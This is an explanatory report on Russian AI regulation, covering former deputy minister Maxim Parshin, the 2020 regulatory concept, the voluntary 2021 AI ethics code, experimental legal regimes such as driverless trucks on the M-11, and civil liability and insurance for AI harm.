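# Maxim Parshin on Russian AI regulation and the AI ethics code as soft law

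## Who is Maxim Parshin, and what policy on AI did the 2020 concept set?

Maxim Parshin is a former Russian official who became Deputy Minister of Digital Development, Communications and Mass Media in August 2018 and still held the post when investigators detained him in July 2023. In those years Russia's government chose to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) lightly. It put help for developers first, encouraged the industry to write its own codes of conduct, and reserved binding restrictions for systems with a high risk of harm. The government set out this policy in its *Концепция развития регулирования отношений в сфере технологий искусственного интеллекта и робототехники* (2020), a "concept" for developing the regulation of AI and robotics until 2024. Parshin served in the government that adopted it, though AI was not officially his field.

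### Parshin's post and the criminal case

Interfax's *Investigators asking court to arrest Deputy Digital Development Minister Parshin* (2023) lists Parshin's duties. He handled the development of information technologies, good conditions for Russian IT companies, the training of staff for the digital economy, the ministry's side of the federal budget, and four communications universities that report to the ministry. The list does not mention AI, but it is a news agency's summary rather than the ministry's own division of duties, so some AI work may have come to him under "information technologies".

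Parshin's public remarks fit his portfolio. In investinregions.ru's *Digital Sovereignty* (2 September 2021), he said that only Russia, the United States and China had competitive digital products, such as social networks, search engines and voice assistants. He asked whether digital sovereignty, a state's control over the digital services and data it relies on, was possible and whether Russia needed it. He favoured "smart import substitution", arguing that if Russia closed its market, its good products would face only domestic competition and would degrade within a few years. He also praised a new tax regime for software companies and cheap loans of up to 10 billion roubles for firms that adopt Russian software. Elsewhere, investinregions.ru quotes him defending digital platforms as convenient for consumers and useful to small businesses. These remarks are about industry and markets, and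 it would be a stretch to infer a position on AI law from them.

On 13 July 2023 Russia's federal Investigative Committee confirmed that it had detained Parshin, and investigators asked Moscow's Basmanny District Court to hold him until 12 September. The court told Interfax that he faced a charge of taking a large-scale bribe. Meduza's *Russia’s Deputy Minister for Digital Development arrested for taking large bribe* (2023) reported this the same day. The ministry told reporters that it was cooperating with the investigation.

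### Who made AI policy

Parshin worked under Maksut Shadayev, the minister whom the Russian Government lists as the official responsible for a state digital programme that runs to 2030. Dmitry Chernyshenko, a deputy prime minister, ranked above Shadayev. In late 2021, Chernyshenko presented the federal project on AI, the state's main package of AI spending, to a council of the upper house of parliament. According to Realnoe Vremya's *Federation Council’s Board decides in Innopolis how to provide digital breakthrough*, he told the senators that six research centres would get 5.4 billion roubles by the end of 2024.

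A different ministry, Economic Development, led the day-to-day work on AI. Oksana Tarasenko, a deputy minister there, headed the federal project in February 2021, according to CNA (2021), an American research organisation that follows Russian AI. The government also had a subcommittee on AI, co-chaired by Maxim Reshetnikov, the economic development minister, and Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank, according to the ministry's *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and one of its main AI developers, had a large stake in the rules the subcommittee discussed. The government abolished the subcommittee in May 2022, according to CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022).

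Weaker evidence also supports this. The senators sent their recommendation for a scheme to compensate people for damage from AI to the Ministry of Economic Development and the central bank, according to Realnoe Vremya's *Russia thinks about accountability mechanism for AI mistakes*. The AI Alliance, an association of large companies, wrote the 2021 ethics code with academics and with support from the same ministry, according to DataGuidance. The agenda in the Russian Internet Governance Forum's *Meeting Report 2021* (2021) lists Parshin on the internet governance panel. The next panel that day, on AI and ethics, had speakers from Sberbank, Microsoft, the Council of Europe, the Skolkovo Foundation and several universities, but none from Parshin's ministry.

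By September 2022, however, the two ministries were jointly revising the plans for bringing AI into the economy, according to a later issue of CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022). So Parshin's ministry had a part in AI policy, but others led the drafting for most of his time in office.

### Soft law, statutes and policy documents

Soft law means written rules, such as codes and recommendations, that no court or regulator can enforce as law. Arzamasov (2023), in *Оптимальная модель правового регулирования в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, likewise describes "soft" regulation of AI as norms that only recommend, as opposed to "hard" regulation. Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko (2025), in *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model*, describe soft law, in the form of codes and declarations, as the path Russia took.

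A government concept and a code of ethics are different kinds of document, although neither can land a company in court. Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025), all at Sberbank, distinguish between strategic documents, legal acts and ethical rules in *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?*. For example, if a statute requires a firm to register its software for reading X-rays as a medical device and the firm doesn't, it has broken the law, and a regulator can stop the sales. If the firm signs a code promising to test the software for bias and then skips the tests, its customers may care, but no court can fine it for that alone. A government concept is an instruction to officials, not to the firm, about what sort of statutes to write.

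The second point of the order that approved the 2020 concept requires federal executive bodies and Roscosmos, the state space corporation, to follow the concept when they make policy and draft rules. The third gives them three months to send the Ministry of Economic Development proposals for carrying it out. Companies have no duties under it. In the overview *Development of AI regulations in Russia*, Daneliya, a practising lawyer, accordingly classes the concept among the documents that only reflect strategic goals.

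### What the concept set out to do

Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed the order on 19 August 2020. The text does not name a drafter. Mishustin announced the approval at a government meeting and said the concept would help remove barriers "from medicine to space", as quoted in ICT.Moscow's *Concept for the regulation of Artificial Intelligence and robotics until 2024* (2020).

The Russian Government noted that Russia had no legislation specific to AI. It also noted that AI systems act with some autonomy but cannot directly grasp legal or ethical norms, so they fit poorly into a legal system built around people who can. The government made stimulating the development and use of AI the priority of regulation. It gave lawmakers three jobs: to lay "mainly stimulating" legal foundations, to find the legal barriers facing developers, and to build a national system of standards and conformity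 assessment, the procedure for checking that a product meets a standard.

The concept then lists ten principles, starting with stimulation. The government also committed itself to self-regulation and codes of ethics, technological sovereignty, equal access for small firms to state data and support, and a "human-oriented" approach whose final aim is the protection of rights and the welfare of citizens. The concept also sets out five ethical norms. Human wellbeing and safety should prevail over an AI system's other purposes. Systems should not harm people on their own initiative, should comply with the law by design and should not unlawfully manipulate behaviour. Humans should keep control of them, but only as far as the system's required degree of autonomy allows, which is a large exception.

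The concept is not fully consistent about when the state may restrict AI, which is the most important question for a policy like this. Its second principle lets officials adopt restrictive rules where a technology carries an "objectively high" risk of harm to people in their dealings with each other, to human rights, or to the interests of society and the state. A few pages later the exception is narrower. Regulation should not limit AI unless there is a high risk to citizens' life and health, though a separate rule bars technology that clearly threatens defence or state security. Only the first wording would permit restricting a system that unfairly refuses people loans, since this may well violate their rights but hardly endangers their lives. The government did not say which wording prevails.

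For concrete cases it prescribed a weighing. Officials should estimate the size of the possible harm, take account of how likely it is, and compare the result with the expected benefit of the technology. Roughly, a restriction is worth considering when

*probability of harm × size of harm > expected benefit*,

with some allowance for what could be done to reduce the risk. The text has no numerical threshold, no ready-made classes of high-risk system and no body with the job of doing the sums. One rule is firm, though: the mere fact that a product uses AI is never a reason to restrict it.

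### The barriers

Much of the concept is an inventory of existing law that the government thought was in the way. Some of the entries:

- In medicine, the law did not settle who answers for harm to a patient when software has taken part in the decision. Developers could not be sure whether an app or chatbot counted as a medical device that needs state registration, and registration was too slow for products that change with every update.
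- In public administration, it was unclear whether officials could use AI to decide on a citizen's complaint, a permit or an inspection. The government wanted a procedure for reviewing such decisions.
- In transport, the law mostly forbade or tightly limited vehicles without a human in charge. There was no procedure for admitting cars of automation levels 4 and 5, the two highest, to public roads. Even driverless machinery on a factory's own closed grounds had no rules.
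- In cities, the government wanted to clear obstacles to "smart" public safety systems, including video surveillance with biometric identification.

The last entry shows a weakness in the whole exercise, because something a developer sees as a barrier may protect someone else. The government acknowledged this problem in general terms and left the most disputed questions open for further discussion, including how to balance protecting personal data with using it to train AI.

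The concept's general remedy was to experiment first, through laws that would let named participants test a technology for a limited time under special rules (an experimental legal regime, or "regulatory sandbox"). Successful exceptions could then become permanent law.

The 2020 concept leaned towards wider access to data. It proposed making state and medical data easier for developers to obtain, loosening the rules for anonymised data, and clarifying the consent rules for research. Parshin's recorded remarks come closest to the concept's subject when he talks about data. In his September 2021 comments, quoted by investinregions.ru, he said, "We don't have any structured document relating to data management." If he was right, the concept's plans for data had not yet produced one. He also asked what counts as data in law and whether the state can require private companies to disclose it, and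 called the matter open-ended. He did not mention AI there, but Igor Drozdov, chairman of the Skolkovo Foundation, did, and argued that Russia could not lead in technology without flexible data rules.

### Liability and insurance

The Russian Government judged that the technology of 2020 called for only gradual changes to particular parts of liability law, not radical reform. It singled out one difficult case, in which a highly autonomous system causes harm through its own decision. Someone must be liable for that harm, but the concept leaves open whether it should be the developer, the owner or the user. Officials were to work out the answer for civil, criminal and administrative law, and to consider extending no-fault liability, under which the victim need not prove that anyone was careless. They were also to consider liability insurance and compensation funds to ensure that victims are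 paid.

The government saw insurance as a way to promote AI adoption as well as compensate victims. It argued that without special provisions, insurers either could not cover AI systems and robots or charged unreasonable prices, which slowed adoption. Some foreign countries allowed certain systems onto the market only with liability cover. Russia could therefore make insurance compulsory in defined cases in place of other rules, so that a developer would buy a policy instead of waiting for a permit.

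Using insurance this way is a neat idea, but the timing is a problem, as the government partly acknowledged in the text. Insurers need accident statistics to set prices, and the government expected to define the terms of insurance only after the legal and technical rules for AI were in place. But insurance was supposed to replace some of those rules. Until the terms existed, an injured person had to rely on the ordinary law of damages, despite the gaps the government had described.

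### Why 2024

The government chose a short horizon because the field was moving quickly, and much of its restraint applied only within that period. Until 2024, lawmakers were to avoid a single legal definition of AI for all industries where possible, and to add no new restrictions on AI products for consumers. The state was also to limit itself, with the law allowing AI systems to make legally significant decisions only in selected cases until at least 2024. The concept did not promise to leave AI alone permanently, and it allowed that lawmakers might later have to adjust particular statutes to new kinds of legal relationship.

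The government expected to adopt a set of legal acts by 2024 that would create a "comfortable regulatory environment" for AI. Soon after the concept came out, a participant in the planning told TASS that the schedule included about 80 acts. The first group covered general matters such as personal data, sandboxes and civil liability, and the second dealt with barriers in particular industries. A draft successor with a horizon of 2030 appeared in August 2025, prepared jointly by Parshin's old ministry and the AI Alliance (www1.ru, 2025).

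## How does the 2021 ethics code work, and why did Parshin favour soft law?

There is no known public statement by Parshin on the ethics code, so there is no good basis for claiming that he favoured soft law on AI or for giving his reasons. His closest recorded remark is about the internet. At the Russian Internet Governance Forum in April 2021, he called for a global pact and a UN body "responsible for developing and implementing legal regulations and standards", according to the Coordination Center for TLD .RU/.РФ's *World consensus essential for internet governance* (2021). He suggested the International Telecommunication Union for this role. If anything, this suggests a preference for formal rules, but he was talking about agreements between states and may well have thought differently about AI companies.

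Other people made the case for soft law. In the same forum's session on AI and ethics, Andrey Neznamov of Sberbank called self-regulation "the most reasonable approach" and said he was working with the AI Alliance on a code for the whole country. RAO's *Neural networks have gained their own code* (2021) also lists the government's Analytical Center among the code's drafters, but not Parshin's ministry. HSE University's account of the signing forum that October does not name him among the plenary speakers.

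Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko explained the choice in an interview with Kommersant (2021), calling the code an instrument of "soft" regulation. He described self-regulation as more flexible for the industry and as an alternative to stricter state rules, one that allowed quick decisions in fields like driverless transport and medicine. Asked whether the code might become compulsory, he said the government was not discussing binding documents, at least until it saw direct risks of ethical breaches. He also said ethics complements law and technical standards and cannot replace them. This is hard to reconcile with calling the code an alternative to stricter state rules, unless he meant a temporary one.

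### Who wrote it and who signed first

The code is voluntary, but the state commissioned it. According to HSE University, Chernyshenko recalled that President Vladimir Putin had asked the AI community in December 2020 for a code. The national AI strategy and the federal project on AI both provided for a code, in line with the 2020 concept.

The first signatories joined the code in late October 2021 at a Moscow forum called "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: The Beginning of Trust". They included Sberbank, Yandex, the telecoms companies Rostelecom and MTS, the oil company Gazprom Neft, the nuclear corporation Rosatom and several universities. More joined at a conference in November, bringing the total to 25. Before the forum, by Kommersant's count, only Sberbank, Yandex and the software company ABBYY had their own AI ethics rules.

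### What signatories promise

The English text of the Alliance for AI's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2021) covers the creation, introduction and use of AI, but only where Russian law and technical regulation do not already do so. Its scope therefore narrows whenever parliament passes a statute on AI. Its recommendations are for systems "used exclusively for civil (not military) purposes". Read literally, this excludes a face recognition system that its maker sells to both shops and the army.

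The code is addressed to "AI actors", who include developers, customers, data suppliers, operators, outside experts who evaluate models, and people who write regulations and standards for AI. Foreigners also count if their systems operate in Russia or affect people there.

There are six principles. Human interests and rights come first, AI actors should be conscious of their responsibility, and humans always answer for the consequences of using AI. The other three are that AI should go where it benefits people, that developing the technology matters more than competition, and that information about its abilities and risks should be as truthful as possible. The duties that matter most here are more specific:

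- **Risk assessment.** AI actors "are encouraged" to assess the risks of a system to people, society and the state, including its effect on human rights, and should monitor those risks over the long term. For critical applications the code encourages an assessment by a neutral third party or an official body in special cases, provided that this harms neither the system's performance and security nor the developer's trade secrets.
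- **Human control.** AI actors should provide human supervision suited to the purpose of the system, for example by keeping records of significant human decisions. A person should be able to cancel socially or legally significant decisions by the system, "where reasonably applicable".
- **Responsibility.** AI actors should not hand moral choices to a system or treat it as responsible for the results. A person or company that the law recognises as responsible must always answer for them. The code has no rule on compensation, which it leaves to ordinary law.

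The code mostly uses "must" where a law already applies, as with personal data, or where the demand is easy to accept, such as using a system for its stated purpose. It tends to use "encouraged" for things that would cost a company money and that no statute yet requires, such as looking for bias or bringing in an outside assessor.

One clause, headed "Control of the recursive self-improvement" of AI systems, is much less permissive in spirit. It calls for state control over the use of "strong" AI, meaning universal systems, and encourages developers to work together to prevent threats from such systems. It does not specify what control would involve or which body would exercise it.

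### The commission, the officers and the register

To join, an organisation applies to a commission, which considers the application and adds the new member to a public register. The organisation should, whenever possible, appoint an AI ethics officer on joining or within two months. The officer is responsible for carrying out the code and is the contact for ethical questions. Officers can also set up internal ethics commissions for disputed cases.

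The AI Alliance runs the central commission's work and its secretariat. According to the code's website, the Alliance for AI's *AI Ethics Code*, Neznamov chairs the commission, and the other members include people from Yandex, MTS, the mobile operator VimpelCom, the Skolkovo Foundation and several universities. One member comes from the government's Analytical Center. The commission has issued recommendations on self-driving cars, digital services, the transparency of algorithms and "digital simulations", and has working groups on medicine, education, justice and journalism.

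The code also provides for a public collection of best and worst practices. Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director of AI development, heads the working group that collects the best practices. He was also scientific editor of the Alliance for AI's *The White Paper on Ethics in AI* (2024), which Neznamov edited and which covers 42 ethical issues. Another group, led by the analyst Andrey Kuleshov, is supposed to set compliance criteria and assess signatories against them. It is the closest thing the code has to an inspectorate, and its members come from signatories such as Sberbank and the Skolkovo Foundation.

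### An example: unfair treatment of job applicants

Suppose a supermarket chain has signed the code and uses an AI system to rank job applicants. Because the system learned from past hiring, in which managers mostly chose men, it ranks women lower. Speakers at the 2021 forum recalled a similar case at Amazon, where a program for screening CVs favored men and the company ended up using algorithms only for the simplest tasks.

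Under the non-discrimination clause, the chain should verify that its data and algorithms "do not intentionally discriminate". It can truthfully confirm this even if its algorithm discriminates, because nobody intended it to. This is a serious gap, since discrimination is often unintentional. Krainov himself told the forum that discriminatory decisions frequently come from correlations in the training data that the developer cannot see. For instance, a phone number or name in the data may reveal someone's nationality, and the algorithm adapts to it.

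The code's next sentence does cover the chain's case, since it encourages AI actors to create and use tools that identify and prevent discrimination by sex, race, age and other traits. Another sentence exempts rules that an AI actor openly declares for different groups of users, so a lender that announces different terms for different ages might rely on that exemption.

Other clauses encourage the chain to assess the system's effect on people's rights, tell applicants that they are dealing with AI and let them end the interaction. A manager should be able to overturn the ranking, and the chain can't blame the software.

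If the chain does nothing, a rejected applicant can complain through a form on the code's website, and the commission promises to review the complaint and reply. But the code gives the commission no power to inspect the system, order a correction or impose a fine, and it sets out no procedure for removing a signatory from the register. The chain risks some embarrassment and perhaps a weaker claim to state support, because the code allows funders to consider membership and compliance.

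The applicant could still sue under labour law, which forbids discrimination in hiring. But she would first have to suspect the software, and the code does not oblige the chain to give her any evidence. In March 2026, more than four years after the code was introduced, a parliamentary deputy, Chernyshov, proposed a federal AI ombudsman to hear such complaints, and www1.ru (2026) reported that no mechanism yet protected citizens and companies from AI errors.

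### Is soft law good enough?

The best argument for soft law is speed. The code got its first signatures ten months after Putin's request, whereas the ministry did not publish its draft framework law on AI until 18 March 2026, according to the law firm KKMP (2026). The AI Alliance has also added recommendations and a separate code for medicine without waiting for parliament. Buryaga and colleagues defend soft law for this flexibility and because it avoids excessive administrative barriers. Yulia Kharitonova, a law professor at Moscow State University, thinks it is too early to write principles for AI into legislation while the technology is growing so fast and lawmakers are still looking for a common approach.

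Ludmila Bogatyreva of the communications agency Polylog told TASS in August 2022 that the code was full of ambiguous phrases that kept people from understanding the rules. As an example, she cited supervision "where reasonably applicable", for which the text gives no criteria. She thought general guidelines were important but a sound regulatory foundation was more important. Sergey Izrailit of the Skolkovo Foundation, who sits on the commission, had acknowledged at the 2021 forum that interpreting the code takes a lot of common sense and that its provisions need to become more concrete. He was worried about explaining good and bad to a truly intelligent machine, a difficulty that also applies to companies.

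Defenders also argue that rules work better when the industry accepts them. The AI Centre at MGIMO, the foreign ministry's university, says developers want a human-centred approach without rigid restrictions. Andzhey Arshavsky, the head of data analysis at Gazprom Neft, called signing the code a declaration and "in a good sense" an advertising campaign, and warned that coercion would kill everything good in it. Krainov argued that users' trust is a company's most valuable capital and that the code is a way to raise it. Vyacheslav Nikolaev, the head of MTS, thought it important for business to limit itself without waiting for binding regulation.

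This argument has some merit, since a bank or a search engine that customers stop trusting will lose money. But reputational pressure depends on customers noticing the harm and being able to leave, and a rejected job applicant is not a customer of the system that rejected her. It also works poorly on firms without a reputation to lose. Yakov Somov, director of the education company Lektorium, told the same forum that a startup should "ignore ethics", look for profit and a stable business model, and leave the ethical questions to the state and the corporations. Arshavsky and a colleague from MTS disagreed, arguing that large buyers would want ethical suppliers. Russian companies did not yet have such requirements.

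Many of the defenders have a stake in the outcome. Neznamov helped write the code, chairs its commission and works for the bank responsible for AI development under the state's plans. Krainov, Kuleshov and Anna Abramova, the director of MGIMO's AI Centre, all sit on the commission. Arshavsky's and Nikolaev's employers belong to the AI Alliance. Buryaga and colleagues have a much looser connection, as they work at HSE University, whose experts took part in the drafting. These ties don't refute the defenders' arguments, and people who build AI know things that legislators don't. But the companies the code is meant to restrain chose its wording, run its secretariat and judge compliance.

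Critics mostly accept the code but want legislation as well. In Interfax's *AI law necessary in Russia* (2024), Alexander Khinshtein, then chair of the Duma's information policy committee, called the industry's ethical declarations "very good" but said a law was necessary because only two existing statutes mentioned AI, both in passing. A. V. Popova (2021), writing in a Moscow law journal, proposed writing legal and ethical principles for AI into the general parts of Russia's legal codes. Abroad, the Council of Europe's committee on AI surveyed 260 people from governments, business and science in 2021. Most of them also favoured stricter state regulation, because they thought recommendations could not solve the practical problems. They wanted organisations to have to prove that an algorithm is safe, and people to have a right to human review.

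A voluntary code can also gain force without a new statute. Ruslan Ibragimov, a vice-president of MTS, pointed out that business custom is a source of law in Russia, so a code could eventually count in court if enough companies sign and apply it. Signatures alone would not be enough, because custom consists of what firms do. For sensitive fields such as medicine, Olga Minaeva of ABBYY proposed a more direct approach, instructing state companies to work only with developers who had adopted the code and followed it. Other developers would lose public contracts, which would give the code a real penalty. In 2021 Chernyshenko promised only to recommend that public bodies and state companies bring their AI projects into line with the principles.

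The exclusion of military AI is harder to defend with any of these arguments. Alexander Osadchuk, acting head of research at the Defence Ministry, told the forum that the technologies were beginning to teach themselves and called for "guaranteed control" over the development of strong AI, but the code does not cover his own ministry's systems. States commonly keep weapons out of civilian rules, and an association of companies could hardly have bound the army. Still, the exclusion means that the principle that a human always answers for a machine's decisions does not apply to military systems, whose decisions may be lethal.

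### Signatures and conduct

The code's register had about 30 signatories after the November 2021 conference, by the AI Alliance's count, and the website now lists 1,294. Chernyshenko was probably too optimistic when he predicted more than 100 by the end of 2021, in TASS's *Over 100 organizations will sign Code on AI ethics* (2021), but the total passed 400 in 2024. The register roughly doubled in September 2024, when, according to DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024), 423 organisations signed on the occasion of a single technology congress.

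The AI Alliance has also signed up foreign organisations, including some from Belarus and Africa. It offers an English version of the code that refers to "national legislation and international rules" instead of Russian law. The Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025) advertised another signing ceremony for international partners in Nizhny Novgorod that June.

There is much less evidence that the code changed what companies do. The code's website has news of signings, awards, forums and recommendations, but none of a signatory withdrawing a system, failing an assessment or receiving a reprimand. Companies may have changed their practices quietly, and Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior Sberbank executive, described the bank's AI ethics committee as one of its most difficult. But Sberbank had ethical rules before the national code existed, so this is weak evidence for the code's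 influence. A mass signing by 423 organisations at one event doesn't suggest that anyone examined their systems first. The code has at least lasted as a statement of government policy. RT (2026) reports that Chernyshenko, speaking to young people in September 2026, was still quoting its rule that responsibility for decisions based on AI's advice must stay with a human.

### The Bank of Russia's code

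The central bank adopted the same method for finance. On 9 July 2025 it announced an advisory code for financial institutions with five principles: human-centricity, fairness, transparency, security and responsible risk management. The Bank of Russia's *Five principles for using AI* (2025) recommends telling clients when they are dealing with AI, letting them refuse, and regularly checking the quality of AI systems. The bank wrote the code after monitoring how financial firms were developing and using AI, according to its information letter to the industry.

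The Bank of Russia favours customers more on disclosure than the AI Alliance's commission does. The commission considers disclosure desirable but opposes a universal requirement, since disclosure may often be unjustified or the use of AI may be obvious. A bigger difference is that the Bank of Russia licenses and supervises the firms that received its code, and a bank has more reason to listen to its supervisor than to an association run by its competitors. The recommendations are still not binding, and the central bank seems to prefer that. Its governor, Elvira Nabiullina, called overregulation the main risk with AI "right now", according to Interfax's *CBR, banks see excessive regulation as main risk for AI development* (2026). She accepted that the law should define basic concepts and encourage Russian models, but opposed detailed restrictions at this stage because, in her view, not everyone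 understands the risks they would address.

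## How do experimental legal regimes work, and who pays when AI causes harm?

A code of ethics cannot suspend a law, so a company with a driverless truck needs the state's permission to depart from any traffic rules that assume a person is driving. Since 2021 Russian companies have been able to get this permission through an experimental legal regime, the kind of regulatory sandbox that the government proposed in its 2020 concept. A 2024 law requires AI developers in a regime to insure against the harm they may cause. Parshin is not known to have commented publicly on the regimes, liability for AI or insurance, and other officials have made the case for them.

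Rustam Tikhonov, who headed the innovation department at the Ministry of Economic Development, told Kommersant in November 2021 that the state was trying to adjust its rules flexibly and watch how the technologies developed, so that it could judge the risks and opportunities from practice. He expected the eventual rules to vary with the danger, since a driverless dump truck in a quarry poses less risk than a passenger plane without a pilot. The case for learning from practice seems right as far as it goes, because lawmakers who regulate a machine nobody has used have to guess what will go wrong.

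### Two laws from 2020

Parliament passed two laws on AI experiments in 2020, both listed by DataGuidance. The law of 24 April, No. 123-FZ, covers only Moscow. It set up a five-year experiment from 1 July 2020, with the city authorities setting the conditions and keeping a register of participating companies. Its main attraction was that it also amended the federal law on personal data so that participants could work with anonymised records, including medical ones.

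The law of 31 July, No. 258-FZ, covers the whole country and created the experimental legal regimes. It is not specific to AI. A company can use it to test delivery drones or remote medical consultations whether or not they involve machine learning. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. A company or sole trader drafts a proposal, as Daneliya explains. The draft identifies the rules that stand in the way, what should replace them, where and for how long, and what could go wrong. Public bodies can propose regimes too.
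2. The Ministry of Economic Development collects opinions, above all from the ministry that regulates the field. For trucks this is the Ministry of Transport. Parshin's ministry has this role only in its own fields, such as telecommunications.
3. The government approves the programme by decree. In finance the Bank of Russia takes the lead instead.
4. The participants run the trial and report on it. They must tell customers that special rules apply. Officials can suspend the regime or remove a participant that breaks its terms.
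5. At the end officials assess the results. They can propose writing the exception into general law, or let it lapse, in which case the old rules apply again.

The 2020 text capped a regime at three years, with a possible extension of one more.

A programme can replace government and ministry regulations fairly freely. It can depart from a federal statute only where a federal law allows this, so in July 2021 parliament passed a further law, No. 331-FZ, which opened parts of the statutes on health care, communications and other fields to experiments. A programme cannot override constitutional rights. For example, a hospital's regime might relax a rule on how doctors consult patients remotely, but it could not take away a patient's right to sue.

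Efremov (2024), in *Перспективы развития экспериментального правового регулирования в сфере цифровых и технологических инноваций*, criticises the growing fragmentation of Russia's rules on experiments. The history of driverless vehicles supports his criticism.

### Driverless trucks on the M-11

Russia began testing driverless cars on public roads before either law existed. A government decree of November 2018 allowed trials in Moscow and Tatarstan from that December until March 2022. The car's owner was liable for an accident unless another road user was at fault. The owner also had to carry additional liability insurance, years before parliament took up compulsory insurance for AI experiments.

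In October 2022 the government used the new law to set up a regime for driverless trucks on the M-11, the motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg. The legal obstacle was that traffic rules give duties to a driver, such as keeping a safe distance and stopping after a collision, and a truck that drives itself has nobody to carry them out. Under the regime, an automated system could do the driving while a test engineer stayed in the cab, ready to take over. Cargo runs began in June 2023.

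Having an engineer aboard makes the trial safer but less informative about liability. If a truck runs into a stationary car, investigators can ask why the engineer didn't brake. If the cab were empty, they would have to ask about the software, the sensors and the people who maintained them, and existing law deals poorly with those questions. The trial can show that the trucks keep to their lane and deliver on time long before it shows how a court would deal with a crash.

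Senators had raised the issue of an empty driver's seat a year earlier, at a meeting in Innopolis, a technology town in Tatarstan. Realnoe Vremya lists lifting some restrictions on driverless cars among the meeting's decisions. The same item mentions a person in the driver's seat during trials, but the wording is unclear about whether the senators wanted to drop that requirement or keep it. They also asked the Ministry of Transport for proposals on the use, equipment and certification of delivery robots.

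### Are the regimes a good way to make rules?

Some Russian lawyers think experimental legal regimes can protect people from harmful uses of AI. Barakina (2021), in *Регуляторные площадки в области правового регулирования применения искусственного интеллекта*, considers a sandbox an effective way to develop law for AI because it allows limited use while protecting the public. Solomatin (2025), in *Экспериментальные правовые режимы как инструмент противодействия дегуманизации технологий*, sees the regimes as a way to prevent abuse and violations of basic rights. This is plausible because a company in a regime has to describe its risks in advance and report to officials, unlike one that quietly releases a chatbot.

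But the protection depends on who monitors the regimes. The Ministry of Economic Development promotes AI, coordinates the regimes and takes part in judging their results, so it has some reason to find that they worked. The participants are also firms that applied because they wanted a rule relaxed. Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko told Kommersant that voluntary participation was one of the principles of the law, but only the companies volunteer, and motorists on the M-11 have no choice about sharing the road with the trucks.

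It would also be too early to treat experimental legal regimes as a proven method of lawmaking. Kovalenko (2025), in *Experimental Legal Regime*, calls them an important tool for balancing established social relations with new technology, but describes their history and practical application as limited.

### What the Civil Code gives a victim

Kristian Bartholin, who chaired the Council of Europe's committee on AI, warned the Moscow ethics forum in 2021 that the social consequences could be extremely destructive if countries did not establish a system of responsibility. Under the ethics code, a human is always responsible for the consequences of using AI. But the code does not specify which person is liable or how much they owe, so a victim has to rely on the Civil Code for that.

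The general rule, in Article 1064, is that whoever causes harm must compensate for it in full unless they prove that they were not at fault. The injured person therefore doesn't have to prove that the defendant was careless, but she does have to prove that she suffered harm and that the defendant caused it.

Article 1079 is stricter. It covers activities that are especially dangerous to others, such as running vehicles, machinery or high-voltage lines. Whoever lawfully possesses the dangerous thing pays even if they did nothing wrong, unless they prove force majeure or that the victim intended the harm. A court can reduce the award if the victim was grossly negligent. In 2010 the Supreme Court told judges to apply the article to any activity that is more likely to cause harm because people cannot fully control it. Taken literally, that description fits an autonomous AI system rather well.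 But the article's own examples are physical hazards, so a judge might hesitate to apply it to a credit-scoring program.

Article 1095 and the articles that follow it also cover defective goods and services. The victim can claim from the seller or manufacturer of a defective product, even if neither was at fault or had a contract with the victim. These rules apply only to things bought for consumer purposes, so they don't help much with software that one business sells to another. They also require a defect. If a program for reading X-rays finds 97 tumours out of 100, as its maker promised, it is hard to call it defective for missing the other three.

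How well a victim does under these rules depends mostly on the kind of harm:

| Case | Likely defendant | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless truck hits a pedestrian | The haulier, under Article 1079 | Little for the victim. The haulier may struggle to recover the money from the developer |
| A clinic's software misses a tumour | The clinic | Proving that the clinic's service was defective and that earlier treatment would have helped |
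| A bank's system unfairly refuses a loan | The bank | Finding out why it refused, and showing a breach of law and a loss |

In the first case the pedestrian does not need to understand the algorithm, which is a great advantage. The uncertainty moves to the dispute between the haulier and its supplier, who can settle much of it by contract beforehand. The bank's customer is much worse off, because she has no injury and may never learn that software was involved in the refusal.

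### Why fault is hard to trace

Kommersant reported that Marc-Antoine Dilhac, an AI expert at the University of Montreal, told a Moscow conference in November 2021 that AI works by "blind" thinking that nobody can fully explain. He argued that responsibility should therefore stay with the developers and those who put the systems to use. His position rules out blaming the AI itself, but it doesn't settle how these parties should divide the responsibility.

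Dmitry Chugunov divides responsibility further in *Возможные направления страхования рисков применения технологий искусственного интеллекта* (2025), a presentation on insuring AI risks. The developer is responsible for flaws in the system's algorithm, training and security. The integrator, the firm that installs the system, is responsible for setting it up and running it correctly. The user has to follow the safety requirements and supervise the system.

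This division is sensible, but a single accident can involve failures by all three parties. In the case of the missed tumour, the developer may have trained the software on images from newer scanners than the clinic's, the integrator may have installed it without testing it on the clinic's machine, and the doctor may have been in a hurry. Each can argue that the harm would not have happened without the others. The Civil Code helps the victim by making people who jointly cause harm jointly liable, so she can collect the full amount from whichever of them has money. But she must first persuade a court that they caused it jointly, and for that she will probably need an expert witness and logs that the defendants hold.

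Putting a human in charge of the final decision makes it easier to find a defendant, and the idea is popular. In a 2021 survey by the state pollster VTsIOM and the organisation National Priorities, 94% of respondents thought that AI in medicine should offer options and a person should decide. But the doctor risks becoming an easy person to blame for a system she did not choose and cannot inspect.

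### Insurance, from Innopolis to the 2024 law

Even when it is hard to say who should pay for harm caused by AI, a state can try to make sure that someone is able to. The digital economy council of the Federation Council, Russia's upper house, discussed this in Innopolis in late 2021. Andrey Turchak, the chamber's first deputy speaker, said it had to be clear who would answer for AI's mistakes. The council called for a mechanism to compensate for harm, by which it meant insurance, according to Realnoe Vremya.

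The council also recommended assessing an AI system's effect on people's rights before anyone introduced it, and writing the ethics code into legislation, although companies had signed the code as a voluntary document only weeks before. Turchak wanted people to be able to challenge an automated decision before "a live person", and he wanted the law to ban giving AI systems discriminatory parameters. Such a ban would help the refused borrower more than insurance would. Parshin does not appear in the published accounts of the meeting. His minister, Shadayev, attended and offered to hold an IT forum in Innopolis, but the accounts record no view from him on compensation.

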